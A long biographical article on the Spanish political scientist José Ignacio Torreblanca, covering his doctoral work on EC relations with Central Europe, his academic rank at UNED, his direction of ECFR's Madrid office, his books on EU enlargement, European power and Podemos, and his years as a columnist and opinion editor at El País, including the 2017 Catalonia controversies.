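# José Ignacio Torreblanca: career, books and the turn to technology and AI

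## Education, university post and leadership of ECFR's Madrid office

José Ignacio Torreblanca Payá (born in Madrid in 1968) is a Spanish political scientist who works on the European Union and, more recently, the politics of technology. He teaches at the Universidad Nacional de Educación a Distancia (UNED) in Madrid, is a distinguished policy fellow at the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), and writes a weekly column for the newspaper El Mundo.

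UNED is Spain's public distance-learning university. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) is a think tank with offices in several European capitals. It publishes policy papers and commentaries and holds events for officials and researchers. Despite its similar name, it is not part of the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet, or of any other EU institution.

Torreblanca's main posts overlap, because he has kept a university career going alongside the others.

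| Dates | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 1997 | Juan March Institute, Madrid | Master's student, then doctoral student |
| Since 2003 | UNED | Profesor titular (a second post at the same rank from 2012) |
| 2004 to July 2007 | Elcano Royal Institute, Madrid | Senior research fellow for Europe |
| September 2007 to May 2016 | ECFR | Director of the Madrid office |
| June 2016 to June 2018 | El País | Opinion editor |
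| September 2018 to July 2025 | ECFR | Director of the Madrid office and senior policy fellow |
| Since 1 July 2025 | ECFR | Distinguished policy fellow and senior adviser to the Madrid office |

### Training

Torreblanca took his first degree at the Complutense University of Madrid, in the department of international relations. In 1991 he moved to the Juan March Institute, whose Center for Advanced Study in the Social Sciences trained a small number of graduate students and paid for their research. He did a master's there and then wrote his doctoral thesis, but the Complutense awarded his doctorate. In his acknowledgements he thanked the international relations department for its generosity to "such an atypical student as myself".

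He defended a Spanish version of the thesis on 17 June 1997, and the five examiners passed it unanimously "cum laude". The English version is 672 pages long. His supervisor was Karl Kaiser, a German scholar of international relations based at the Deutsche Gesellschaft für Auswärtige Politik, a foreign-policy institute in Bonn. Torreblanca also worked there for a time.

The thesis examines how the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, struggled to keep its promise of closer ties with the former communist countries after 1989. The Community's main instrument was a set of association agreements, signed in 1991, covering free trade, political dialogue and financial cooperation. In *The European Community and Central Eastern Europe, 1989-1993*, Torreblanca (1997) followed the talks with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia from the Commission's first draft of a negotiating mandate to the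 revision of the agreements in 1993. The talks opened in December 1990 and had reached deadlock by the following summer. France used its veto in the crisis of September 1991, and Spain used its own in a dispute over steel.

Torreblanca argued that the Community wanted association but made it difficult because of how it took decisions. Power was dispersed and agreement had to be general, so when a foreign-policy aim clashed with a domestic interest, the domestic interest would win. For example, every government could favour helping Poland in principle, and one government with a steel industry to protect could still hold up the text. He rejected the alternative explanation that, because the treaties separated foreign policy from external trade, the member states took the large political decisions and the Community then failed to carry them out.

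His evidence came largely from inside the Community. Two departments of the European Commission approved the project and gave him access to unpublished documents in Brussels, which he supplemented with interviews. A long annex traces the mandate through the Commission's papers and two readings in the Council, where the member states negotiate, and sets out, sector by sector, the governments' reservations about textiles, coal and steel, farming and fisheries, and the movement of people. These sources gave him a much closer view than official communiqués could have, though one from the perspective of Brussels. The documents are firmer evidence than the interviews, because the interviewees remain anonymous and nobody else can question them.

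Torreblanca continued to write about enlargement for years afterwards. Philippe Schmitter, a political scientist who had discussed the work with him during stays at the institute, co-wrote two book chapters on it with him, in 1999 and 2001. Torreblanca also published his own book on the subject in 2001.

He was also a Fulbright scholar at George Washington University in Washington and a researcher at the European University Institute in Florence. His official biographies give no dates for either stay, but ECFR describes the one in Florence as postdoctoral, which would place it after June 1997. His UNED staff page, *Jose Ignacio Torreblanca Paya*, lists him as "a Professor" at the American university. The Spanish word *profesor* covers almost anyone who teaches at a university, so the English title probably overstates his position.

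### Rank and teaching at UNED

The word "professor" has also caused confusion about his position in Madrid. UNED lists him as *profesor titular de universidad*, a permanent civil service post one rank below *catedrático*, or full professor. The nearest American equivalent is a tenured associate professor.

Candidates reach either rank through a public competition, but the tests differ. *Resolución de 9 de febrero de 2012* (2012), published in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, contains the rules that applied to Torreblanca's later appointment. Candidates for catedrático take a single test, which includes presenting an original piece of research. Candidates for titular take two. In the first, they have up to ninety minutes to present a record of past work, a teaching plan and a research plan, and then answer the committee's questions for up to two hours. Those who win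 at least three votes go on to the second test, a lecture. The committee draws three topics by lot from the syllabus of a course the candidate has chosen. The candidate picks one, prepares for ninety minutes and speaks for up to an hour, but may not simply read out a text.

Torreblanca won tenure in 2003, when UNED first made him profesor titular in a resolution dated 14 July and published on 7 August (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2003). The university had announced the competition in November 2001, but somebody challenged the committee's choice. The challenge failed, the committee confirmed its proposal, and the rector signed the appointment some twenty months after the announcement. Torreblanca had held the rank for nearly nine years when the gazette published a later appointment in May 2012.

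In the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 18 de mayo de 2012*, the rector appoints the "Profesor Titular de Universidad" José Ignacio Torreblanca Payá to a post "de la misma categoría" (of the same category). He therefore changed posts in 2012 without changing rank, subject area or department. The resolution does not explain why he competed again. The new post fit him closely. UNED wanted someone to teach the political system of the EU, preferably with research on its political process, its institutional reforms, and its enlargement and deeper integration.

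English descriptions of his rank vary. ECFR now calls him a senior lecturer, a fair British rendering. CCCB's *José Ignacio Torreblanca*, a speaker's page from the Barcelona centre for contemporary culture, uses "tenured lecturer", which is less elegant but hard to misread. An older profile, ECFR's *José Ignacio Torreblanca*, uses "Professor of Political Science", which is acceptable only if the reader recognises it as a translation from Spanish. Some online descriptions wrongly call him a "full professor".

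He still teaches the undergraduate course named in the 2012 competition, *Sistema político de la Unión Europea*. His other undergraduate course covers the EU as an international actor. He also supervises final-year projects and teaches a master's course, *Las crisis y el proyecto europeo* ("The crises and the European project"). He contributed chapters on the European Union, globalisation and approaches to empirical research to a 2006 Spanish edition of Michael Sodaro's introduction to political science.

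### From Elcano to ECFR

By the time that textbook appeared, Torreblanca was also working at the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank for international and strategic studies, where he was senior research fellow for Europe from 2004 to July 2007. His work there was closer to current policy than his thesis had been. In March 2006, for instance, he and Sorroza wrote for the institute's series of analyses (Sorroza and Torreblanca, 2006). In the same period heנproduced a study of Spain's first twenty years in the EU with Sonia Piedrafita and Federico Steinberg. Elcano published it with the European Parliament's office in Spain. He now sits on the institute's advisory council.

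He went from Elcano to ECFR, which was just starting up, and became the founding director of its Madrid office. According to UNED, he directed the office from September 2007 to May 2016 and again from September 2018 to July 2025, but ECFR gives one unbroken period from 2008 to 2025.

The better-supported start date is 2007. ECFR's older profile dates his position to the organisation's launch across Europe that year, and an earlier UNED biography, *El mundo en que vivimos*, written for a lecture series, gives September 2007. Both may rely on information Torreblanca supplied, so they can't be treated as independent sources, but they are more precise than the later ECFR profile. He may have taken the job in the autumn and the office may have opened some months later, in which case both years would be correct.

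Torreblanca was opinion editor of El País from June 2016 to June 2018 and returned to ECFR that September. "From 2008 to 2025" therefore covers two terms, separated by more than two years. Francisco de Borja Lasheras, who had written an article on Spanish foreign policy with Torreblanca in 2014, appears to have run the office in between, though neither institution names a successor in its account of Torreblanca's career.

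His second term as head of ECFR Madrid ended on 1 July 2025. He then became senior adviser to the office, and his research post changed from senior policy fellow to distinguished policy fellow in ECFR's geoeconomics and technology programme. Some sources still give his old titles, including *José Ignacio Torreblanca*, a speaker biography from MWC Barcelona, the mobile industry's trade fair.

### What the Madrid job involved

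As director of ECFR's Madrid office, Torreblanca had to explain Spain to colleagues elsewhere and keep people in Madrid informed about events abroad, and he did plenty of both. He discussed Spanish politics on the organisation's podcast alongside Piotr Buras, who covered Poland, and joined the heads of other national offices to talk about the European Parliament elections. Before Spain's 2023 general election, he wrote that the conservative People's Party led the polls but that uncertain alliances left the country's direction open.

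The events dealt with Europe's relations with other regions. ECFR and the Japanese embassy in Madrid held an online debate on an alliance between the EU and the Indo-Pacific. Another event gave Venezuelan civil-society groups a chance to say how the EU and the United States should coordinate their policies. In July 2023, days after EU leaders met their Latin American and Caribbean counterparts, participants in a closed meeting discussed the results and how Spain might use them during its presidency of the Council of the EU.

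He published throughout this period, usually with a co-author. In 2013, when the euro crisis had made the EU's powers an urgent question, he and the German economist Sebastian Dullien published the policy brief *What is Political Union?*, subtitled "Three choices for a more integrated Europe". In April 2014, a month before the European Parliament elections, he and ECFR's director, Mark Leonard, published *The Eurosceptic surge and how to respond to it*. Both papers were part of his wider work on how the crisis was affecting European democracy, which included a 2013 chapter whose title translates as "From the EU's democratic surplus to its democratic deficit". He also wrote with José M. de Areilza about the euro from a Spanish perspective.

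His other concern in those years was Southern Europe's neighbours. After the Arab uprisings he worked with Eduard Soler and Hélène Michou on how Europe should support political transitions in North Africa. They argued for a "joined-up approach" in a September 2014 article in *The International Spectator*, and Torreblanca and Michou wrote a related chapter on combining defence, diplomacy and development in Spanish foreign policy. This work involves a problem recognisable from his thesis, that separate parts of government can each pursue a sensible policy and still produce a poor one between them.

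After his return in 2018 he spent more and more of his time on technology, but he continued to work on general foreign policy. *Strategic interdependence*, an ECFR policy brief of October 2023 listed among his works, argues that middle powers, countries with weight of their own but without the reach of the United States or China, are shaping a fragmented world for which Europe has not prepared. It recommends a foreign policy built around Europe's many ties with others. A commentary listed on his ECFR profile argues more bluntly that "strategic autonomy", the EU's usual phrase for being able to act alone, is defensive and sends the wrong message, and that Europeans should treat interdependence with allies and partners as desirable. In November 2024 he made a similar case about Brazil in a brief with Carla Hobbs and Pawel Zerka. They argued that Brazil and Europe both want room for manoeuvre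 between Washington and Beijing, and have made little use of what they have in common.

That advice works only as long as allies do not use the relationship as a threat. By January 2026, the American president wanted to own Greenland, and Torreblanca warned that annexing it could destroy both the EU and NATO unless European leaders acted firmly. When the United States later threatened Spain with a trade embargo for refusing it access to Spanish military bases, he urged European leaders to show that they could refuse American demands when their interests required it.

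## Books on EU enlargement, European power and Podemos

Torreblanca's first book is also about whether European governments can act together under pressure, as is much of what he wrote over the next decade and a half.

### Promises to the east

In *The Reuniting of Europe*, Torreblanca (2001) traced the promises that western leaders made to Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia after 1989 through the bargaining that followed. The book evidently grew out of his doctoral thesis. It has a little over half as many pages as the thesis and takes chapter titles such as "Fragmentation", "Collapse" and "Breakdown" from it.

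Torreblanca begins *The Reuniting of Europe* well before 1989. In the 1960s NATO members agreed on the interest rates they would charge the communist bloc, so that they could trade credit for political concessions. Britain broke the agreement in 1964 and Italy in 1966, and soon western governments were competing to lend. The bloc received some $67 billion in credit between 1974 and 1981. Each lender gained exports and jobs, but Torreblanca concludes that together they financed the survival of the Soviet bloc and let its leaders put off reform.

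A dispute over beef in September 1991 followed much the same pattern. In the thesis, Torreblanca reconstructed it round by round from the minutes of the ministers' meeting. Talks on the association agreements had stalled in July, but after hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow in August, the Community's foreign ministers promised to speed them up. Frans Andriessen, the Dutch commissioner in charge of external relations, drew up a more generous offer, which included raising the three countries' beef and lamb quotas by 10 per cent a year. He met opposition even inside the Commission, where its French president, Jacques Delors, wanted the beef concessions cut back. Delors later complained about the distance between the Community's "Sunday speeches" and its "daily actions".

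The foreign ministers met on 6 September. Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, which chaired the meeting, supported the offer as it stood. The other members wanted changes. France, Ireland and Belgium asked for "triangular operations", in which the Community would pay for eastern meat to go to the Soviet Union to keep it out of the Community's own market.

Andriessen first offered special safeguards on textiles, then agreed to subtract any meat sold to the Soviet Union from the quotas. The Dutch chairman, Hans van den Broek, went further and proposed sending half of each year's increase to the Soviet Union. That seemed to satisfy Belgium. But Roland Dumas, the French foreign minister, kept repeating that his instructions did not allow him to accept anything less than the whole amount "today", and van den Broek had to close the discussion.

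The quantities were tiny. Torreblanca puts the extra imports for the following year at 550 tonnes of beef and 900 of lamb, when the Community consumed 3 million and 4 million tonnes respectively. In a footnote he gives the much larger figures that Andriessen quoted to the ministers, 11,000 and 18,500 tonnes, but even these are less than 0.5 per cent of consumption.

Torreblanca concluded that France was willing to damage its reputation over so little because of domestic politics. "Mad cow" disease had depressed beef sales, the slaughter of East German herds had added to the surplus, and France was losing the argument over reform of the Community's farm subsidies. The prime minister, Édith Cresson, was new and unpopular. Four days before the meeting she had lunch with Raymond Lacombe, the leader of the main farmers' union, and the day before it Lacombe called a national demonstration for 29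 September. A veto that visibly harmed France's standing abroad would persuade farmers that the government was prepared to fight for them.

Later events support this reading. On 30 September, the day after some 200,000 farmers marched in Paris, Dumas accepted less than he had turned down on the 6th. Sales to the Soviet Union would reduce the eastern quotas only if they took place, and French officials knew that Soviet buyers had no use for live cattle to fatten. Lacombe declared victory anyway. The minutes are good evidence of what Dumas said, but his motive is an inference from press reports and timing. Still, it is hard to think of another reason why a government would block an agreement, despite the damage this did, and then settle for a worse one.

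Spain behaved in a similar way in December. Its ambassador had already settled a dispute over eastern steel, but the industry minister, Claudio Aranzadi, arrived in Brussels on the day of the signing and reopened it. The prime ministers of the three countries waited in the building while he argued, and he obtained little more than the ambassador had.

Textiles turned out differently. Portugal had a vulnerable industry and good reason to obstruct, but the Community was able to shorten the timetable for removing its textile tariffs from ten years to six because it promised aid to the regions that would suffer. So domestic interests do not always defeat foreign-policy aims. Aid can win over a government that fears a material loss, but it is little use when the government needs to show its voters that it is fighting.

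At a summit in Copenhagen in June 1993, the Community's leaders accepted for the first time that the eastern countries would become members, but they added only modest trade concessions. Torreblanca thought it a paradox that governments found it easier to adopt an entirely new policy than to improve the one they had. Karl Kaiser wrote one of the endorsements that the publisher printed for *The Reuniting of Europe* (2001), but he was not a neutral judge because he had supervised the thesis.

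### Three explanations of enlargement

If domestic interests were so strong, it is not obvious why the EU admitted ten new members in 2004, most of them poor and eight of them formerly communist. In *The Three Logics of EU Enlargement*, Piedrafita and Torreblanca (2004) compared three possible explanations. They borrowed an image from the political scientist Donald Puchala, who in 1972 had likened researchers of European integration to blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant and disagree about what it is.

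| Explanation | How governments decide | What they agree on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | They know what they want in advance and bargain for it | A compromise that reflects their relative power | The Franco-German deal on farm spending, 2002 |
| Identities | They do what their place in a community requires of them | A course of action that fits shared values | The offer of membership, 1993 |
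| Arguments | They give reasons that others can test, and may change their minds | The case that all of them find most convincing | The quarrel over which candidates to start with, 1997 |

The two authors give the most space to interests, which explain a great deal. In 2001 Spain realised that its regions would lose EU funds, because poorer countries would lower the average against which the EU measured poverty when they joined. It then threatened to oppose Germany's request for a seven-year delay before eastern workers could move freely to Germany. The following year France and Germany settled the hardest financial question between themselves. France kept the farm policy, and Germany got a limit on spending so that its contributions would not rise.

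The most striking evidence that identities mattered is the EU's treatment of Turkey. In 1992 the American organisation Freedom House gave Turkey the same score for political rights as Poland and Hungary, and the same score for civil liberties as Romania. Yet the EU promised membership to the eastern countries, including Romania, and kept Turkey waiting. Piedrafita and Torreblanca suggest that Europeans felt a kinship with the eastern countries but not with Turkey. That may be right, but Turkey was also large and poor, so a government that cared only about costs would have made the same choice.

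The third explanation is that the EU had always presented itself as open to any European democracy, so no government could respectably oppose enlargement because it was expensive. Reluctant governments had to say instead that the candidates were not ready, because their laws did not match the EU's or they mistreated minorities. Others could check these claims, and the candidates could fix the problems that were real. Excuses for delay thus became conditions that a country could meet. This can happen even if nobody is sincere, so it is hard to use the episode as evidence that anybody was persuaded.

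The 1997 example has the same problem. The Commission wanted to begin negotiations with only five eastern countries. Sweden, Denmark and Italy objected that this would draw a new dividing line across Europe. Piedrafita and Torreblanca say the three countries won the argument, so that all the candidates could start together and finish at their own speed. This overstates the result. As Piedrafita and Torreblanca themselves note when they discuss interests, the EU opened accession talks in March 1998 with the group the Commission had recommended. The remaining eastern candidates joined the general process but did not begin accession talks until 2000.

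They also use this one decision to illustrate all three explanations, which shows how loosely the evidence constrains them. They acknowledge this, saying they offer "visions" and not a test of theories. Read as a set of visions, the article is a useful correction to the beef story. Interests account well for the terms on which the eastern countries joined, but less well for why governments that fought over every tonne never abandoned enlargement.

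Piedrafita and Torreblanca published the article in the French journal *Politique européenne* in 2005, and scholars still categorize enlargement this way. *Enlargement reimagined*, a 2025 article by Ghincea and Pleșca in The Loop, adds "demarcation", the EU's effort since Russia invaded Ukraine to secure its perimeter and reduce its dependence on others. Like Piedrafita and Torreblanca, they think a choice between values and interests is too simple.

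### Power in fragments

Torreblanca's second book on Europe, *La fragmentación del poder europeo* ("The Fragmentation of European Power"), came out in 2011. By then, the EU had gone within ten years from launching a currency and expanding eastwards to being widely dismissed as irrelevant.

Torreblanca thought Europe had plenty of power. It had the world's largest economy, gave the most development aid and was, though people tended to forget it, an enormous military power. But its governments held and used this power separately, so together they often achieved very little. He then went through the consequences, starting with the rise of Asia and Europe's demographic decline. A chapter on "fragments of power" covers waste and diplomacy, and later ones cover enlargement fatigue and Europe's dealings with the United States, China and Russia. His headings are livelier than those of the thesis.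 The introduction opens with "My embassy is prettier", and the pages on China come under "Hugging the panda". He thought decline was avoidable and that an honest look at Europe's weaknesses was the first step towards overcoming them.

Calling Europe strong because its members' combined resources are large assumes that they would use them for the same ends. Sometimes they would. Governments that each keep a small embassy in the same distant capital, for example, could share one and lose only some prestige. But sometimes they disagree about what to do. In March 2011 France and Britain voted at the United Nations to authorise force in Libya while Germany abstained, and sharing equipment would not have resolved that disagreement. Torreblanca's earlier research suggests that conflicting aims are harder to overcome than duplicated resources. In 1991 the Community already had a common trade policy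 and a single negotiator, but a dispute about meat still stopped it.

### Who governs?

By 2014 the euro crisis had raised a different objection to the way Europe took decisions, which was that electing a new government seemed to make little difference to economic policy. Governments that needed loans, or feared they soon would, had to accept conditions from other governments, the Commission and the European Central Bank. In Spain a Socialist government cut public-sector pay and froze pensions in May 2010. Voters voted it out in November 2011, and the conservatives who replaced it made further cuts.

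Against this background, Torreblanca wrote *¿Quién gobierna en Europa?* (2014), a short book on how to rebuild democracy and win back citizens. In *Who rules in Europe?*, ECFR's English version of his article about the book, he proposes that people discuss how much democracy there should be, at which level and among whom, as well as whether there should be more Europe or less. He describes Europe as a political arena in its own right that has yet to become a democracy. He says it already has policies and politicians but needs more room for politics, with the instruments and resources to support it, so that voters can choose between real alternatives both at home and in Europe.

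Part of this goes back to the thesis, where he observed that when authority is spread so widely, nobody can say who is responsible for a result. He also noted there that Europe had no true political parties, public opinion or mass media of its own, which is the obvious difficulty with the later proposal. The French farmers of 1991 took part in politics vigorously, putting pressure on a government they had elected, but they did so inside one country, over a decision that affected several. More politics of that kind would make European decisions harder to reach, so the proposal depends on getting voters to argue across borders.

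The European Parliament election of May 2014 was an early test of the idea. For the first time, the main party families named candidates for president of the Commission, and national leaders chose Jean-Claude Juncker, whose group had won the most seats. Five years later, the leaders instead chose Ursula von der Leyen, who had not been one of the parties' candidates.

In *Unión Europea y Estado de bienestar*, a review for a Barcelona journal of international affairs, Crespo Alcázar (2014) discussed the book together with Luis Moreno's *Europa sin Estados*, a work on political union published the same year. He placed both in the debate about the EU that followed the economic crisis. Xavier Vidal-Folch reviewed the book in El País, and the historian Santos Juliá reviewed Torreblanca's next book there. Torreblanca was writing for the paper at the time, so neither review was entirely independent.

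### Podemos

The first election with lead candidates also produced a shock in Spain, where Podemos ("We can"), a left-wing party only four months old, won 8 per cent of the vote and five seats. By November it was leading some national polls. That month Torreblanca published an ECFR commentary, catalogued by European Sources Online, titled "Are Voodoo Politics bewitching Spanish voters?". The title suggests he had little enthusiasm for what those voters were hearing.

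His book *Asaltar los cielos* ("Storming Heaven") came out in 2015 and covers the origins and direction of Podemos. The title recalls an October 2014 speech in which the party's leader, Pablo Iglesias, said that heaven is taken by assault, not by consensus. The image comes from Karl Marx, who used it about the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government of 1871.

Iglesias and several other founders of Podemos were political scientists at the Complutense, where Torreblanca had taken his first degree. They had studied the left-wing governments of Latin America and the work of Ernesto Laclau, an Argentine theorist of populism, who held that a movement can unite people with different grievances by setting "the people" against an elite. In Spain, unemployment had passed 25 per cent, corruption cases had touched both main parties, and in May 2011 protesters had filled the squares of Madrid and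 other cities. Television debates then made Iglesias famous. The crisis alone doesn't explain Podemos, since Portugal went through a similar one without producing a new party of the same size.

Podemos's future was much harder to judge in 2015, before it had fought a general election. The party wanted to overtake the Socialists and lead a government. It came close that December, when it and its regional allies won nearly 21 per cent of the vote and 69 seats. It then joined forces with the older United Left for a repeat election in June 2016. Together they won 71 seats, the same total as they had won separately in December, but received about a million fewer votes and again finished behind the Socialists.

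The leaders soon fell out. Íñigo Errejón, the main strategist of the early campaigns, lost a struggle over the party's direction in 2017 and left two years later. Podemos and its partners entered government in January 2020 as the junior members of a coalition led by the Socialists. By then they had 35 seats, about half their peak, so they took office through the kind of agreement that Iglesias had scorned in his speech. He left politics in 2021. In the general election of 2023 Podemos ran as part of Sumar, a broader left-wing alliance, and took five of its 31 seats. It broke with the alliance within months and stood alone in the European election of June 2024, winning 3.3 per cent of the vote.

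## Columnist and opinion editor at El País, then columnist at El Mundo

Torreblanca began writing for El País in June 2008, nine months after he joined ECFR, and stayed for ten years. When he started, El País was Spain's best-selling daily, a centre-left paper founded in 1976, the year after Franco's death. According to UNED, his weekly column appeared first in the international pages and later in the "Claves" ("Keys") section. From 2010 to 2016 he also wrote a blog, Café Steiner. The name recalls the critic George Steiner, who thought coffee houses helped make Europe a single place.

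In May 2011 the Spanish edition of *Foreign Policy* ranked him among the ten most influential new intellectuals in Spain and Latin America. In 2015 he won the press category of the Salvador de Madariaga prize for European journalism, named after a Spanish diplomat and writer who campaigned for European unity. The Association of European Journalists awards the prize with the Madrid offices of the European Commission and the European Parliament, two institutions he had often criticised sharply.

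### The columns on Europe

Torreblanca often complained that Europeans talk about themselves while the world gets on without them. In *A toss of the coin*, written before Ireland's second referendum on the Lisbon Treaty in October 2009, he hoped that an Irish "yes" would end this. Ireland voted yes, but within two years he wrote that hardly anyone knew the treaty and that its achievements were invisible.

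That verdict comes from *Five reasons why Europe is cracking up*, a long essay that El País published on 15 May 2011. Torreblanca begins with that spring's news that Denmark had brought back border controls, that France and Italy were restricting free movement after the uprising in Tunisia, and that Germany had broken with its allies over Libya. He contrasts this with the confidence of ten years earlier, when the EU was drafting a constitution. Despite the English title, he counts four "fault lines": values, the euro, foreign policy and leadership. He traces them all to a single cause, leaders with no long-term view who turn every disagreement into a fight for "a victory that can be shown off back home". The beef dispute of 1991 had followed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

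His most careful argument is about the euro. Germany and its allies blamed the crisis on government overspending and prescribed discipline. Torreblanca replied that Greece, which was poor, and Ireland, a rich champion of deregulation, had ended up in much the same trouble. He therefore thought a common cause was more likely, and identified it as a single monetary policy without the fiscal policy and financial regulation to balance it. He warned that if creditors went on treating the crisis as a moral failing, either the debtor societies would rebel or the creditors would try to push them out.

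Both things nearly happened in July 2015, when Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms and the German finance ministry suggested that Greece leave the euro for a time. But Greece stayed, and so did every other country. François Godement, a French specialist on China and a colleague at ECFR, had made roughly this objection to the essay in *The EU in the doldrums*. He pointed out that people had written off the United States after Vietnam, when Japan was catching up, and after 2008, and that anyone could draw up a similar list of weaknesses for China. The criticism is fair, because Torreblanca says only that Europe *could* break apart, which is hard to deny, and his list of weaknesses does not show how likely that was.

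He took up the political side of the crisis on 13 November 2011, as economists who had not stood for election were replacing the prime ministers of Greece and Italy. In the English version, openDemocracy's *Democracy put to the test*, he argues that politicians who impose cuts lose their voters, while those who refuse lose the confidence of the markets and then their colleagues' financial support. So they hand over to technocrats, whose only claim to govern is that they will get results. If the technocrats fail too, he writes, voters will turn to populists. Meanwhile, voters in the creditor countries are rebelling against paying for the rescues, so governments on both sides have less room to compromise.

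Torreblanca adds that democracy has existed in the city state and in the nation state, but that nobody has yet had to make it work at two levels at once. He returned to this problem in *¿Quién gobierna en Europa?*. He thought the euro had two design faults: it lacked a common treasury and a political system with enough legitimacy to support it.

The essay makes the new prime ministers sound less legitimate than they were, since both had to win a vote of confidence in an elected parliament. It did well as a forecast. The Five Star Movement, a new protest party, took about a quarter of the vote in Italy's next election, in February 2013, and the radical left won power in Greece in January 2015.

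His ordinary columns were much shorter and relied more on an image. In *Brussels has fallen* (El País, 19 February 2015), Torreblanca asks readers to imagine the title as a headline. He calls the EU an empire, though a peaceful and law-based one, and says that empires usually fall from within. Jihadists threatened it from the south and Russia from the east, while half of Europe quarrelled over whether Greece was signing "a programme or an interim agreement" and the other half wondered whether the EU had any point. He concludes that when the barbarians arrive, nobody will be there to meet them.

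The joke is better than the argument. In 2011 he had said that rival explanations of the debt crisis were central, and that the German one "must be contested". Here he treats the same debate as a distraction from the real dangers. He may have changed his mind in four years, but Greece's creditors and its new government were arguing about how much of its budget Greece could control, which is the question of democracy he had raised in November 2011.

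### What an opinion editor does

In June 2016 Torreblanca left ECFR to become El País's opinion editor, or *jefe de opinión*. The opinion pages of a Spanish daily contain signed articles and unsigned editorials, which give the newspaper's own position. An opinion editor commissions articles from outside writers, selects from unsolicited ones, edits them, decides when they run and organises the writing of the editorials. An editorial board discusses the paper's line and the newspaper's editor has the last word, so the editorials from Torreblanca's time in the job, unlike his signed columns, are not good evidence of what he thought.

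Boston University's *EU-Views* (2016), an interview about the polarisation of European politics, calls Torreblanca "Editorial Director of El Pais", which in English might suggest that he ran the newspaper. Antonio Caño was its editor from May 2014 to June 2018. The interview is dated 20 April 2016, before Torreblanca became opinion editor, so somebody must have updated the description later.

He probably joined the editorial board earlier than his UNED staff page suggests. The page lists this role together with the editorship, from 2016 to 2018, but according to the biography printed with *Brussels has fallen*, he joined the paper's "Editorial Council" in May 2014. The biography is better evidence because it dates from the time.

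Torreblanca continued to write columns while editing other people's. In *The People vs. Washington*, published on 12 November 2016, four days after Donald Trump's election, he attacked the idea that the people had risen against the elite. He pointed out that some 60 million Americans had voted for Hillary Clinton, and argued that an elite of 60 million is a contradiction. The point is neat, but most of those who blamed "the establishment" meant party leaders and donors rather than everyone who voted for their candidate.

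Later that month, in *@RealDonaldTrump* (2016), Torreblanca wrote about how the president-elect communicated with the public. Trump had used YouTube to announce that he would abandon a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries, and Twitter to threaten Barack Obama's agreement with Cuba. Torreblanca thought the absence of an intermediary mattered more than the newness of the medium, because every populist wants to reach the public directly. As opinion editor of El País, he had just become an intermediary himself, and within a year other writers were accusing the newspaper of keeping them from their readers.

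### Catalonia

On 1 October 2017 the government of Catalonia held a referendum on independence that Spain's Constitutional Court had suspended. Police used force to close some polling stations, and most opponents of independence stayed at home. The Catalan authorities reported a turnout of 43 per cent and a "yes" vote of 90 per cent. On 27 October, after most of the opposition had walked out, the 135-member regional parliament voted for independence by 70 to 10 (Democracy Now!, 2017). The Spanish prime minister, Mariano Rajoy, then dissolved the parliament and dismissed the Catalan president, Carles Puigdemont, and his cabinet.

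He did so under article 155 of the constitution, which allows the central government to take over a region's powers. El País (2017) reported on 29 October that the first significant effect was the removal of Josep Lluís Trapero, the head of the Catalan police. Prosecutors prepared charges of rebellion and sedition against the ousted ministers.

El País firmly opposed Catalan secession, and some of its contributors objected to how it did so. Columbia Journalism Review's *Spain’s most famous paper stumbles amid Catalonia independence crisis* (2017) describes several cases from that October. The historian Joan B. Culla and the writer Francesc Serés left, saying editors had censored their criticism of the government in Madrid. The political scientist Jordi Matas said on Twitter that the paper had dropped one of his opinion pieces, and implied that Catalonia was the reason.

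The best-known case was that of John Carlin, a British journalist with a Spanish mother, who had written for El País for nearly twenty years. In October he published an article in The Times of London, headlined "Catalan independence: arrogance of Madrid explains ...", that sharply criticised the government and the king. Days later El País ended his contract, which was due to run into 2018.

Democracy Now! said the paper had fired Carlin for the article. David Alandete, the managing editor, told the Columbia Journalism Review that neither the article nor Carlin's opinions on Catalonia had been the reason. He would not say what the reason was, arguing that a private company did not have to explain why it had stopped working with a contractor. The timing makes Carlin's case look strong, and Alandete's denial does little to weaken it because he gave no other explanation.

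That October, Carlin declined to discuss the reasons for the decision. The following April, he told the Catalan news site VilaWeb (*John Carlin*, 2018) that he saw "an element of irrational rage" in it. He said he had always opposed Catalan independence and that the separatist leaders had been irresponsible and childish, but that this wasn't enough in Madrid, where people expected him to scorn the separatists as well.

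Alandete acknowledged that El País had a position on breaking up the state, but said its journalists were defending the constitution rather than the government. That distinction has some merit, because the Socialists, then in opposition, also supported direct rule, so a newspaper could favour it without working for Rajoy. Critics also suspected a financial motive, because the paper's owner, Prisa, had debts of at least €1.5 billion and needed the goodwill of banks and politicians. The Columbia Journalism Review called such claims "at best circumstantial", and Alandete denied any contact between the newsroom and the business side.

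He was less convincing about some of the reporting. On 20 October he wrote that protesters in Barcelona had taken "weapons and ammunition" from a vandalised police car. The Civil Guard, the national police force that owned the car, told the Columbia Journalism Review that there had been no weapons, but police documents show that protesters took backpacks containing bullets, clothes and identity cards, and soon dumped them in a cemetery.

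The paper's reports of Russian interference caused a longer argument. From September 2017 El País reported that the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, together with large numbers of automated accounts, were spreading separatist messages online. Alandete wrote some of these reports, and in December he explained them to a British House of Commons committee investigating fake news. Researchers from ECFR's Madrid office and the Elcano Royal Institute, both former employers of Torreblanca, appeared with him. M. C. McGrath, founder of the data project Transparency Toolkit, later told the same committee that the evidence did not support the claims.

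It was easy to verify that RT and Sputnik were covering the crisis heavily, but much harder to establish whether the accounts that repeated their stories were automated or directed from Moscow. In November 2017 Spanish ministers said that some of the activity came from Russian territory, but they did not blame the Russian government. Torreblanca later researched disinformation himself, but the coverage discussed here was news reporting and did not come from the opinion section.

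The complaints of Culla, Serés and Matas relate more directly to Torreblanca's job, since an opinion editor chooses which signed articles to print. But the Columbia Journalism Review does not name him or say who rejected their work, and Carlin did not blame him in the VilaWeb interview.

### The change of editor

On 1 June 2018 parliament removed Rajoy in a vote of no confidence, and the Socialist leader, Pedro Sánchez, became prime minister. El País (2018) announced on its front page of 7 June that Soledad Gallego-Díaz was the proposed replacement for Caño as editor. She had joined the paper soon after its foundation and had been its deputy editor, its readers' ombudsman and a correspondent in five cities. The staff voted that evening, and the board confirmed her the next day, as The Local (2018) reported.

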